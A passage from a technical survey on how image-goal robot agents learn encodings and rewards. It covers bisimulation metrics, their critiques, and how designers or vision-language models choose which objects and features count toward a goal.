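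The recorded actions must also be independent of the distractors. If an operator always turns on a lamp before steering the robot left, the lamp helps to predict the action. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) adapts multi-step prediction to continuous control and finds that the adapted version is still vulnerable to distractors correlated with what the actions influence. Its own method removes this correlation by making the robot act at random.

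### Controllable and wanted

An encoder that kept exactly the controllable state could still give a poor reward. Lamb and colleagues define that state to include whatever the agent can move, such as objects within reach of the arm, and whatever affects its movement, such as an obstacle. But the person who set the task may want only one of the reachable objects moved.

A person may want the agent to take into account things it can't control. A car's actions don't change a traffic light, but the right action depends on the light's colour. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that an encoding can be as good as possible for predicting actions and still lack information needed for some reward functions. Training the encoding to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't always fix this. They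 also proved that an encoding trained to be predictable from the previous encoding and action, while staying as varied as possible, is sufficient for every reward function. But that encoding keeps everything that can be predicted, including the clock.

Image-goal agents more often have trouble with things they can control but that don't matter to the task. In the arm-and-puck example, an encoder that outputs (arm, puck) keeps the whole controllable state, but its latent distance still ranks aligning the arm above pushing the puck to its goal. Training with inverse dynamics probably makes this worse by spreading the arm's positions further apart, because an error in the arm's encoded position makes almost every action harder to recover, while an error in the puck's position matters only during contact.

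AC-State avoids that weighting because its codes are discrete labels, with no useful distance between them. Lamb and colleagues instead count how often each action led from one code to another and find the shortest path to the goal's code. The length of that path is a step count, so it has the same advantages and faults as temporal distance.

The recorded actions show that the robot can move a cup, the puck and its own arm, but not which of these the person cares about. Bisimulation encoders get some of that information from a reward.

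## Bisimulation encoders

A bisimulation metric is a distance between states that depends only on the rewards that follow from them. Two images that look nothing alike are 0 apart if the agent would collect the same rewards from both. Ferns and colleagues defined the first such metric for reinforcement learning problems in 2004. In 2020, Castro introduced the on-policy version that most deep-learning methods use, which considers only the actions that the agent's current policy takes:

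d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ · W(P(s), P(s′))

Here r(s) is the policy's average reward in state s, P(s) is the probability distribution over the next state, and γ is the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance d it moves. If each state has only one possible next state, W is the distance d between the two next states. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, one way to compute it is to start with 0 for every pair of states and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

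### A worked example

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy leads straight to the goal, state 0, where the agent stays and collects a reward of 1 at every step. States 1 and 2 are one and two steps from the goal and give no reward.

- d(0, 1) = |1 − 0| + 0.9 · d(0, 0) = 1
- d(1, 2) = |0 − 0| + 0.9 · d(0, 1) = 0.9
- d(0, 2) = |1 − 0| + 0.9 · d(0, 1) = 1.9

Destrade and colleagues trained their encoder to make latent distance to the goal match the discounted step count, which is (1 − 0.9^h)/0.1 for a state h steps away.

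If two states differ only in the video playing on a screen behind the robot, their rewards are equal and their next states also differ only in the video. The distance between them is therefore 0.9 times the distance between the next pair, which is 0.9 times the distance between the pair after that, and so on, so it can only be 0. An encoder that matches this metric discards the video without a mask if the policy doesn't react to the video.

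If the reward is the same everywhere, every bisimulation distance is 0. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image then matches the metric perfectly. This is the collapse described earlier for world models without a decoder.

The on-policy metric can also merge states that the agent needs to distinguish. If the puck is one push to the left of its target in one state and one push to the right in another, both states have a reward of 0 and lead to the goal, so the distance between them is 0. A policy that received only this encoding couldn't know which way to push. The 2004 metric avoids this by taking the largest difference over all actions, since pushing right solves the task from only one of the two states. That maximum is hard to compute when the observations are images and the actions are continuous.

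### DBC

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that its latent distances would match the on-policy metric. They called the method Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC:

1. The agent acts and stores each image, action, reward and next image.
2. Training draws a batch of these transitions and pairs each one with another at random.
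3. A world model predicts the next encoding of each as a Gaussian distribution, P̂.
4. The encoder trains on the pairs with the loss below.
5. SAC, the learning algorithm that SMORL also used, updates the policy. The error in its value estimates trains the encoder as well.

The loss for a pair with encodings z_i and z_j and rewards r_i and r_j is

J = (‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j))²

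The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance. For Gaussians, it has a simple formula that depends only on how much their means differ and how much their spreads differ.

The main tests used simulated robots that had to walk, run or spin an object, with rewards from the simulator. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the background with natural videos, DBC did substantially better than methods that learn by reconstructing or contrasting images. In a driving simulator with changing weather and light, DBC's car covered an average of 179 metres per episode, compared with 123 for SAC alone and 107 for DeepMDP, an earlier method that trains the encoder to predict the reward and the next encoding, without a metric loss. DBC's driving results came from three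 training runs, and its crashes were harder on average than DeepMDP's.

### Whether the metric produced the gains

DBC combines a metric loss with a world model, a value loss and a particular network design, so a better score doesn't show which part caused it. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) compared DBC and four later metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP. It used 14 image tasks with several kinds of background, and 20 tasks in which the agent received sensor readings mixed with random noise, for a total of 370 combinations of task and noise setting.

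DBC did worst of all the methods. SimSR, a 2022 metric method, did best in most of the sensor tasks, and RAP, from the same year, did best in most of the image tasks. SAC and DeepMDP also did well, although neither has a metric loss. The greyscale video backgrounds that earlier papers relied on as a test were little harder for them than plain backgrounds. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has learned to ignore distractions.

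Much of the difference between methods came from normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each encoding to a standard range. SimSR does this by design. The table gives the average reward (maximum 1,000) in two of the noisy sensor tasks, before and after Luo and colleagues added a normalising layer to every method.

| Method | Four-legged robot runs, before | After | Finger turns an object, before | After |
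|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 234 | 484 | 178 | 496 |
| DeepMDP | 381 | 891 | 168 | 926 |
| DBC | 220 | 291 | 98 | 96 |
| SimSR | 847 | 833 | 885 | 917 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR. SimSR did much worse without self-prediction, the loss for predicting the next encoding.

Luo and colleagues also measured how well each encoder filters out noise. Let P be the average latent distance between two observations that differ only in their noise, and N the average distance between two observations picked at random. The denoising factor is

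DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

An encoder that ignores the noise completely has a factor of 1. If random pairs are 3 apart and pairs that differ only in noise are 1 apart, the factor is 0.5.

To isolate the metric's effect, they trained a second encoder on the same data with only the metric loss, while an ordinary SAC agent chose the actions. The metric loss removed some noise, but less than self-prediction alone. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement. In these tasks, then, most of the gains came from self-prediction and normalisation.

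The denoising factor measures whether the encoding ignores the background, but not whether latent distance shrinks as an object approaches its target, and an image-goal agent needs both. The tasks were mostly locomotion, with the simulator's own reward and no goal images, so the study doesn't show how well a metric loss would work with a robot arm and a puck.

### Sparse rewards

The on-policy distance between two states is at most the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 10. The limit is a serious problem for goal-reaching tasks with sparse rewards. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every recorded reward is 0, so the limit is also 0 and training pulls all the encodings together.

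*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) replaces the recorded rewards with predictions. For each state and action, a network outputs a Gaussian distribution over rewards, with a minimum width. The metric uses the average absolute difference between samples from two such distributions. If both have the same mean and a standard deviation of σ, that average is 2σ/√π, about 1.13σ, so the distance stays above 0 even where no state has a reward.

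This prevents the metric from collapsing, but the noise carries no information about the task. If σ is the same everywhere, it adds as much distance between two images that differ only in the background as between an image with the puck far away and one with it nearby. Any useful difference has to come from the means. To make the means more useful, Liang and colleagues train the network to predict the total discounted reward over several steps, so that states shortly before a reward also get a higher mean. They also use the metric to reward the agent for exploring, and report that their system beat recent methods on Meta-World and in two-dimensional mazes.

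### Dependence on the policy

The on-policy metric ignores the background only if the policy does. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 now and another gives a reward of 1 a step later. With γ = 0.9, both are worth the same, so an optimal policy could take one when the wall is blue and the other when it's red. Two images that differ only in the colour of the wall would then have immediate rewards of 0.9 and 0, and the encoder would have to keep the colour. Luo and colleagues point out more generally that even an optimal policy doesn't guarantee that the metric removes distractions. They add that practical methods compute the metric from data that earlier policies collected and from a learned world model that makes errors.

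Averaging over the policy's actions causes a different error. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, in each of which the policy picks one of two actions at random. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the rewarded action is different in each state. The average reward is 0.5 in both states and both lead to the same next state, so the metric gives them a distance of 0 even though the best action differs.

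They address this by comparing state–action pairs, replacing the difference between two average rewards with the average difference over all pairs of actions. In the example, the four equally likely pairs of rewards are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with differences of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the reward term becomes 0.5. But the reward term is also 0.5 between either state and itself, or a copy with a different background. While the policy is random, the new definition therefore no longer gives zero distance between states that differ only in background, which is the property that made the metric attractive for removing distractions.

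Zhang, Wang and colleagues' method also learns how to weight immediate rewards and next states. They added this revised metric to an existing agent, DrQ-v2, and tested it on nine control tasks, with three training runs for each. With the original metrics of SimSR and MICo (a 2021 method), the agent did worse than DrQ-v2 alone in seven of the nine tasks. With the revised metrics, it did better in all nine using SimSR's distance and in eight using MICo's. The tests had no distracting backgrounds, so they don't show whether the revised metric filters out irrelevant content.

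### Distances between tasks

The metrics described so far assume one reward function, whereas an image-goal agent has a different one for each goal image. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the metric by comparing pairs of a state and a goal. Their method is called Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation, or GCB. The distance between the pairs (s_i, g_i) and (s_j, g_j) is

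d = |r(s_i, g_i) − r(s_j, g_j)| + γ · W(next states of i, next states of j)

Here r(s, g) is the reward for the policy's action in state s under goal g. In the comparison of next states, each next state keeps the goal of the state it came from.

Two tasks are analogous if this distance is 0. Closing a red drawer on the left of the table is analogous to closing a blue one on the right if the policy needs the same number of steps for both.

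GCB uses two encoders. The pair encoder φ(s, g) trains on a loss like DBC's, with recorded next images in place of a world model. The state encoder ψ takes a single image and trains so that

ψ(g) − ψ(s) ≈ φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)

The term φ(g, g) encodes a task that is already finished. This structure lets a person specify a goal by example. The agent encodes its own camera image with ψ and receives φ(s_a, g_a) from two images of another scene, one with the drawer open and one with it closed. It then has to make the same change to its own drawer. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also tested the ordinary case, in which the policy receives a goal image of its own scene.

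The experiments used a simulated Sawyer arm. In one environment, it had to open or close a drawer to a given position. In the other, it either positioned a drawer or pressed a button that moved a second drawer. Each scene had a drawer of random colour, position and orientation, plus up to four other objects, and some versions had videos in the background. The agent learned only from 50,000 recorded steps of a scripted expert with added noise, which reached its goal in about 80% of attempts.

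The table gives the percentage of test episodes solved in new scenes, averaged over five training runs. CPV also does arithmetic with encodings but has no metric loss. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call the pair encoder on its own the naive version of DBC for goals.

| Method | Drawer | Drawer, video | Button and drawer | Button and drawer, video | Goal by example | Goal by example, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
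| GCB | 53.3 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 32.2 | 40.3 | 30.3 |
| Pair encoder alone | 26.9 | 26.1 | 35.8 | 25.5 | n/a | n/a |
| CPV | 40.0 | 20.9 | 22.8 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 12.1 |
| Variational autoencoder | 46.3 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 11.5 | 28.0 | 11.2 |
| Raw pixels | 48.3 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 13.6 | 13.2 | 12.1 |

GCB's advantage was clearest with video backgrounds and with goals given by example. With plain backgrounds, its lead over raw pixels on the drawer task was within the margin of error, and a variational autoencoder did better on the button and drawer tasks. The pair encoder did poorly by itself, so the gain depended on combining the metric with the state encoder.

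An encoder that matched the metric exactly couldn't have produced the results with goals given by example. If pressing the button and closing the drawer each take 20 steps, both tasks have a reward of 0 until the last step and 1 afterwards, so the distance between them is 0. The encoder would give both tasks the same code, and the policy couldn't distinguish them. Since the trained policy solved 40% of the episodes with goals given by example, the encoding presumably kept more information than the metric requires. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the number of steps a task takes affects which tasks count as similar.

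### The reward GCB trained on

GCB is described in general terms as giving a reward of 1 when the next state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this would require the arm and every loose object to match the goal image. But in the experiments, the reward for the drawer task was 1 when the simulator's position for the drawer handle was within 0.05 units of its goal position. For the button task, it was 1 when both the button and the handle of the second drawer were close enough to their goal positions.

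The reward came from the simulator's true positions, not from a latent distance, and it ignored the gripper's final pose, the drawer's colour and the loose objects. When Hansen-Estruch and colleagues looked up a task's nearest neighbours in the pair encoding, the drawer's colour and the loose objects differed, but the robot's position relative to the drawer was similar. A reward that depended only on the handle and the button would lead an encoder to drop colour and clutter. So these results show that the encoder can follow a correct reward, but not that it can find the relevant objects from goal images alone.

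### The circularity

RIG and its successors use a latent distance as the reward because nobody has supplied a better one. Training a bisimulation encoder on that reward would preserve the reward's errors, as the arm-and-puck example shows. If the policy holds still, each bisimulation distance is the difference in reward divided by 1 − γ, or 10 times the difference when γ is 0.9. The table compares each of two states with the finished scene, in which both the arm and the puck match the goal image.

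| Reward used to train the encoder | Distance from finished scene: arm aligned, puck 0.5 away | Distance from finished scene: puck home, arm 0.8 away |
|---|---|---|
| Minus squared latent distance, latent (arm) | 0 | 6.4 |
| Minus squared latent distance, latent (arm, puck) | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 if the puck is home, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the original latent omits the puck, training doesn't push the new encoder to include it, except where the puck obstructs the arm. Repeating the process with a reward computed from the new encoder doesn't restore the puck. If the original latent contains the puck but gives more weight to the arm, the new encoder does too. Only the reward in the bottom row makes the encoder treat the two finished pucks alike.

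But someone who can compute that reward can train the policy on it directly. The encoder might still speed up learning, as DBC was meant to do, but the agent doesn't need a latent distance to measure progress.

### Reusing the encoder for new goals

A correct reward may be available only during training. A simulator, or a lab with sensors on every drawer, can supply true positions while the encoder learns. After deployment, those measurements are unavailable, and the robot has only a goal image to specify the task.

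Some evidence suggests that bisimulation encoders can transfer to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained DBC's encoder on a simulated robot that had to walk, then froze it and used it to train the same robot to stand and to run. They proved that an exact bisimulation encoding contains everything that affects the current or future reward, so it can be reused for any new reward that depends on the same factors or fewer. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' policies worked with drawers in new colours and positions, and needed no reward at test time.

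The same proof also implies a limit on transfer to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an encoder trained for walking, which won't help with picking up objects because the objects don't affect the walking reward. GCB's new scenes, like its training scenes, always involved a drawer or a button. If a test goal had shown one of the loose objects in a new place, an exact encoder would probably have discarded that object as clutter.

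Training on a wider range of goals would avoid this. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that if every possible state serves as a goal, their encoding is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. However, a goal that specifies the whole state also specifies the arm's pose, so the pose affects the reward again and the encoder has to keep it along with everything else.

Policy transfer is also not evidence that a latent distance works as a reward, though there is some reason to think GCB's would. If the encoders matched their targets exactly, ‖ψ(g) − ψ(s)‖₁ would equal the discounted number of steps the policy needs to finish the task, as in the worked example at the start of this section. Because GCB's reward ignores loose objects, this count would also leave out the time to put a misplaced cup back on its shelf, which an ordinary temporal distance includes.

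Testing this would require freezing ψ, giving a new agent goal images of unfamiliar drawers, and training it on the latent distance alone while the simulator records whether the drawers end up in the right position. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues used ψ and φ only as inputs to a policy trained on the true reward, so their success rates don't answer the question.

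## Which objects and features count: the choice left to the designer

When Hansen-Estruch and colleagues wrote GCB's reward, they decided which objects counted. An agent that has only a goal image isn't told which objects count, and the same image can represent different tasks.

### One picture, two tasks

Suppose Ana and Ben show a robot the same photograph of a cup on a table with its handle pointing right. Ana cares only about the cup's position, while Ben also wants the handle to point right. The robot can finish with a turned cup, in the right spot with its handle pointing left, or a shifted cup, 5 cm away with its handle pointing right. Ana prefers the turned cup and Ben the shifted one.

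A latent distance depends only on the current image and the goal image, so it ranks the two outcomes the same way for Ana and Ben. If the turned cup gets the smaller distance, the ranking is wrong for Ben. If the shifted cup does, it's wrong for Ana, and a tie is wrong for both. This conclusion comes from reasoning, not an experiment, and it applies to any encoder.

The argument applies only when an agent can't or shouldn't match everything in the photograph, because a complete match would satisfy both people. Agents often run out of time, as in the arm-and-puck example, and some of what the photograph shows may be impossible to restore or not worth restoring. The argument also doesn't show that an encoder is wrong for everyone. An encoder that ignores handles suits Ana, but before she or Ben took the photograph, its designer had already decided that handles don't count.

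The robot needs more information from the person to tell the two tasks apart, and several goal photographs would help. Ana's would show the cup in nearly the same spot with the handle at various angles, while Ben's would all look much alike. One simple rule is to divide each error by how much that feature varies among the photographs. For example, the position might vary by 1 cm in both sets, and the handle's angle by 90° in Ana's and 5° in Ben's.

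| Outcome | Position error | Angle error | Cost from Ana's photographs | Cost from Ben's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned cup | 0 cm | 180° | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 36 = 36 |
| Shifted cup | 5 cm | 0° | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The rule now ranks the outcomes correctly for each of them. It needs either an encoding that separates position from angle or enough photographs to estimate the variation directly in the latent. It also treats anything that happens to stay the same across the photographs as part of the goal, which would include the robot arm's pose if the arm was parked in the same place every time.

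A reward signal also distinguishes the tasks, because Ana and Ben would score the turned cup differently, but someone has to measure the cup. Describing the task in words takes less work, since Ana can just add that the handle doesn't matter.

### The choices inside each method

Without such information, the person who builds the system decides what counts. The decision enters at a different point in each method.

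| Method | What a person chooses |
|---|---|
| ROLL | What the camera sees while the arm moves alone, since anything added later counts as the object |
| Shahriar and colleagues' mask | The target's colour or name, and a camera on the robot, which the mask-size reward requires |
| DOCK | Which object to mask, and position as the property to measure |
| SMORL | The matching threshold and the penalty for a missing object |
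| SRICS | The size of the penalty for disturbing other objects |
| Slot-MPC and Causal-JEPA | The number of slots, and whether the cost includes all of them |
| Transporter | The number of keypoints, and the video that trains them |
| Haramati and colleagues' Chamfer reward | The number of particles, and which ones the filter drops as part of the robot |
| Temporal distances | The recordings or the exploration method, which determine how long each change seems to take |
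| Inverse dynamics | The behaviour that produces the recorded actions, and the weight of the loss |
| DBC and GCB | The reward function |

Some of these choices, such as the number of slots, look purely technical but still affect which objects count.

Designers also choose which features count when they define success in a test. The Push-T test in *Causal-JEPA* counted the block's angle, while Liu and Ding's kitchen tasks counted only the object's position, so a cup on its side in the right place would pass. Judging success from the ground truth avoids the encoder's mistakes, but the criterion still reflects one person's reading of the goal image.

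### Features of a single object

Choosing the right object does not settle which of its properties should match the goal. Haramati and colleagues note that an object's colour may matter only if the goal depends on it, and that the relevant attributes are usually not specified for the agent in advance. They therefore keep the encoder simple and let the policy learn which attributes matter. The policy learns this from the reward, so whoever defines the reward makes the choice.

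The image-based reward uses appearance only to match objects, so it fails when the task is to change an object's appearance. Suppose the goal image shows a lamp switched on, and the lamp is already in the right place but switched off. If the two appearances are similar enough to match, the reward is at its maximum before the agent does anything. If they are too different to match, the agent gets a fixed penalty until the lamp looks nearly right, so the reward gives it little guidance.

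Colour can also identify either one object or a whole category. Haramati and colleagues trained an agent with only three cubes. In one test, they gave it a goal image with up to three cubes of different colours and a table with four cubes of each colour. The agent sorted all the cubes, pushing each one towards the pictured position of the cube of the same colour. But someone who wanted just one red cube in the pictured spot, and the other three left alone, could have used the same image.

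An encoder can also drop a property that its training images never varied. Haramati and colleagues' encoder, trained on cubes, represented star-shaped objects as cubes and longer blocks as several cubes stuck together. The agent still pushed the stars well because the task depended only on their positions. It would probably have failed a task that required telling a star from a cube of the same colour.

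Orientation is harder to recover than position in some encoders. Hu and colleagues trained linear readouts on frozen encodings and measured how much of the variation in each quantity the readouts explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. With DINO-WM's features on Push-T, the scores were 0.93 and 0.97 for the block's two coordinates but 0.84 and 0.59 for the cosine and sine of its angle. On the Cube task, the readouts recovered the cube's position almost perfectly from LeWM's encoding but scored −0.26 on one component of the gripper's rotation.

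Some properties don't appear in the image. An opaque cup looks the same from the side whether it's full or empty, and a closed drawer looks the same whatever is inside, so no encoder can recover their contents from those views. Contact is often ambiguous too, since a gripper may look the same whether its fingers are pressing on the cup or a millimetre away. Shahriar and colleagues supplied touch signals for lifting. The designer has to know that the task needs such a measurement before choosing the sensors.

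### SCALE, a list of chosen variables

Hu and colleagues had pointed out that an object's position can be readable from a latent but hardly affect distances between latents. In SCALE, they train the encoder so that these distances follow an explicit list of state variables that they chose.

An object's position can be fully decodable from a latent yet have little effect on latent distance. Suppose a latent has four independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, and two of them hold the object's position. Halving those two loses no information, because a decoder can double them. But each then contributes, on average, a quarter as much to the squared distance as each of the other numbers. The correlation between squared latent distance and squared object distance falls to 1/√17, or about 0.24. Shrinking the two numbers to a tenth of their original size lowers the correlation to 0.01, and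 a decoder can still recover the position exactly.

SCALE adds a loss to LeWM that raises this correlation. Let q_i be the chosen variables for frame i, each rescaled to the same spread. The loss is

L_corr = 1 − corr(‖z_i − z_j‖², ‖q_i − q_j‖²)

Each training step computes the correlation over 4,096 pairs of frames, half with both frames from the same short clip and half with frames from different recordings. The labels are simulator variables stored with every training frame. The planner needs only images, so it works as before.

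Hu and colleagues say they picked the variables with "a simple human prior", leaving out velocities and redundant coordinates. For Push-T, they kept the pusher's position and the block's position and angle. For Two-Room and the ball maze PointMaze, they kept only the moving object's position.

The next table compares SCALE with LeWM, DINO-WM and a control. The control uses the same labels, but trains the encoder so that a small network can predict the variables from the latent. Correlation is the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in the chosen variables. Success is the percentage of goals 25 steps ahead that a sampling planner reached, averaged over five search budgets and two training runs.

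| Task | Correlation, LeWM | Correlation, SCALE | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWM | Success, SCALE | Success, control | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 51.7 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 82.5 | 92.7 | 83.3 | 98.2 |
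| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 90.4 |

The correlation improved greatly on every task, but success rose by only 2.5 to 6.5 points except in Two-Room, where it rose by 10.2. On Push-T, the control did slightly better than SCALE, although its correlation was only 0.18. Hu and colleagues suggest that the control's more precise encoding of position and angle may have helped there. Tracking the chosen variables more closely was therefore useful, but poor tracking wasn't the main limit on planning to nearby goals.

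The list also gives the robot more weight than the name "task-relevant state" suggests. On Cube, six of its nine numbers describe the gripper (three for position, two for rotation and one for how far it's open) and three describe the cube. All nine have the same spread, so the gripper accounts for two thirds of the target distance between two random frames, on average. Someone who wants only the cube moved would have chosen a different list, because an encoder that matched this target perfectly could still rank aligning the gripper above moving the cube.

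Hu and colleagues tested whether the selection matters by replacing it with the simulator's full state, which has 22 numbers on Cube. Success changed by at most 1.2 points in seven of eight comparisons, and they conclude that SCALE isn't sensitive to the selection. But the full state only adds variables, such as velocities. The comparison doesn't include a selection that leaves out the gripper or the pusher, which is the choice that matters most to someone who cares only about the object.

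The weight of the loss matters too, at least on PointMaze. With one training run per setting, success was 80.2% without the loss, 91.7% with a weight of 0.03, 83.4% with a weight of 0.1, which SCALE uses everywhere, and 75.2% with a weight of 1.

Outside a simulator, someone would have to measure the chosen variables during training, perhaps with markers or extra cameras. They would also have to choose new variables for a task that depended on something else, such as whether a cup is full.

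### Handing the choice to a sentence

A sentence can specify which object matters and omit the rest. Strohm and colleagues tested this on SLIM, their pushing benchmark, with the world model they had repaired using inverse dynamics. They left the model unchanged and trained a small network, the language-goal head, to produce the goal encoding from a sentence and the current image. The planner uses that encoding instead of the encoded goal image.

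The head was trained on 40,000 simulated scenes, each with six frames from successive stages of a push. Given one frame and a sentence describing the next stage, it learned to output the next frame's encoding.

On the navigation task, where the pusher only has to reach a coloured zone, the planner succeeded 84% of the time with the head and 100% with the goal image. The head could have been ignoring the colour and directing the pusher to where targets usually appear. To test this, Strohm and colleagues swapped the named zone with the other one, which put a decoy in the usual place. The pusher ended closer to the named zone in all 300 episodes and succeeded in 252, compared with 253 without the swap. When the sentence named a colour that wasn't in the scene, success fell to 10%.

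When the goal was given as one sentence, the head solved only 6% of medium object-pushing trials and 4% of hard ones, compared with 30% and 17% for the goal image. On the medium level, even the fixed-direction policy, which ignores the goal, did better.

Strohm and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a mismatch between sentences and encodings. A sentence describes a set of acceptable states, but the head outputs a single point. "The red object is at the green zone" is true wherever the pusher is, whereas every training frame shows the pusher in one place. The planner minimizes the distance to an encoding of the whole scene, so the pusher's position counts again even though the sentence doesn't mention it. A cost function that was zero for every state the sentence allows would avoid this, but the head doesn't provide one.

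More detailed instructions, with a sentence for each stage (such as "Position the pusher behind the red object, aligned with the green zone"), raised success to 25% on both levels. That was about as good as the goal image on the medium level and better on the hard one. However, a person or another model then has to describe how to do the task as well as what the result should be. When the instructions used nouns that never occurred in training, success fell to 9% on the medium level and 6% on the hard level.

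### Letting a vision-language model choose

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It can therefore look at a scene, read an instruction and name the objects or points that matter, without training on the robot's own data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, built a system in which GPT-4o writes the goal as a set of small Python functions:

1. A segmentation model divides the camera image into masks. The system groups the DINOv2 features inside each mask into five clusters and puts a candidate keypoint at the centre of each.
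2. A depth camera gives each candidate a 3D position. The system drops candidates within 8 cm of another.
3. GPT-4o receives the image with the remaining candidates numbered, along with an instruction such as a request to pour tea.
4. It splits the task into stages and writes cost functions of the keypoints for each. A value of 0 or less means that the condition holds. Some conditions apply at the end of a stage and others throughout it.
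5. An optimiser searches for gripper movements that satisfy the conditions while a tracker follows the keypoints.

For pouring, one function brings the spout above the cup's opening, and another keeps the teapot upright on the way. Orientation counts only if one of the functions depends on it. For Ana's cup, GPT-4o could write a condition on position alone. For Ben's, it could add a condition on the line from the cup's centre to its handle, but this would require a keypoint at both places, and the 8 cm rule may leave a small cup with only one. Huang and colleagues probably chose that distance to avoid clutter, but it could prevent the model from expressing Ben's goal.

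The system ran on two real robots, with ten trials for each of seven tasks. It succeeded in 44.3% of trials when its models chose the keypoints and conditions, and in 68.6% when people supplied them. An earlier system, VoxPoser, succeeded in 10.0%. When the experimenters moved objects during the task, the system's success rate, averaged over three tasks, was 26.7% with the models' choices and 46.7% with people's. The 24-point difference in the main test is a rough estimate of how much letting the models choose lowers the success rate.

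Huang and colleagues also inspected the failures by hand. The tracker caused the largest share because it often lost hidden points. The choice of keypoints also caused a considerable share, when the system proposed no keypoint where the task needed one or GPT-4o referred to the wrong one. In clothes folding, GPT-4o sometimes left out steps the operator expected. Huang and colleagues don't treat this purely as an error, because people often have their own preferences for how to fold a garment.

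Choosing the wrong objects or features causes more failures in some systems and tasks than in others. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a vision-language model picks keypoints and plans their paths, and a trained policy follows those paths. The most common failure was the policy not completing the path, which happened in 26% of runs, followed by wrong keypoints. The researchers also replaced each of the model's outputs with a human-made one. Hand-picked keypoints helped most in a sponge task, while a scripted path made performance on a drawer task nearly perfect.

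In *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026), keypoint selection was the most common cause among 48 failures. The model often had trouble finding points that met the condition it had described.

A robot can also successfully grasp the wrong object. In an example from *FIT-MAC* (2026), the instruction was to take the bowl next to the cookie box. The detector found the candidate bowls, but the vision-language model chose the one next to a ramekin, and the robot grasped it without difficulty. A latent distance or mask reward computed for that bowl would have indicated progress.

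*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) makes a finer distinction, between a user's own object and others of the same kind. The system compares each candidate's appearance with that of the user's object and highlights the best match for the robot. Sometimes a look-alike scored higher than the real object, and the robot went to the look-alike. The highlight was correct in every relevant view in only 49.1% of failures on a real robot. On two other test sets the figures were 86.9% and 78.6%, so most failures there came from manipulation rather than the choice of object.

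### Whether better models would remove the choice

They plausibly would, at least in everyday use, because most goal images have a conventional reading that a model trained on a great deal of human text and images can often guess. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did not need to be told that an empty drinks can belongs in the recycling, or that the two sleeves of a sweater usually fold together. A pixel loss does not include such conventions. The 24-point gap between automatic and human-annotated goals also came from a 2024 system that missed and misnumbered keypoints, and better perception should reduce such mistakes.

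Pretrained encoders also provide some support without any words. DINO-WM's distances followed SCALE's chosen variables much better than LeWM's did on four of the five tasks, although its encoder never saw those variables. But DINO-WM planned less successfully than LeWM on three of the tasks. Its prediction errors were much larger on Push-T and Reacher, so its distance may not explain the lower success there. The chosen variables include the pusher and the gripper, so a high correlation doesn't show that DINO-WM's distance gives the object enough weight. Sakib and colleagues' test of DINOv2 features suggests that it may not.

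Better perception can't recover information that isn't in the picture. If 70% of the people who take that cup photograph want only the position matched, a system given only the photograph can be right for at most 70% of them, by always assuming the majority's reading. A perfect model of what people usually want would reach that limit and still fail Ben every time. To do better, the system needs more information from the person, such as who they are, what they have asked for before, the answer to a question, several photographs or a sentence describing the goal.

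Keeping more detail in the encoding does not settle which objects and features count. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues on conceptual grounds that a useful world model is one whose state fits the task, not the one that preserves the most information. Even if an encoder recorded a handle's angle perfectly, the designer would still have to decide whether the angle matters for the task.

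So the choice of objects and features may move into the prompt, or into the defaults a model acquired in training. This can make mistakes harder to notice. The 20 labelled images behind Haramati and colleagues' filter are a fixed set that anyone can check once, but a vision-language model chooses again for each scene, and small changes in the wording or the view may change its choice. If the robot then carries out the wrong task smoothly, its movement won't reveal the mistake.

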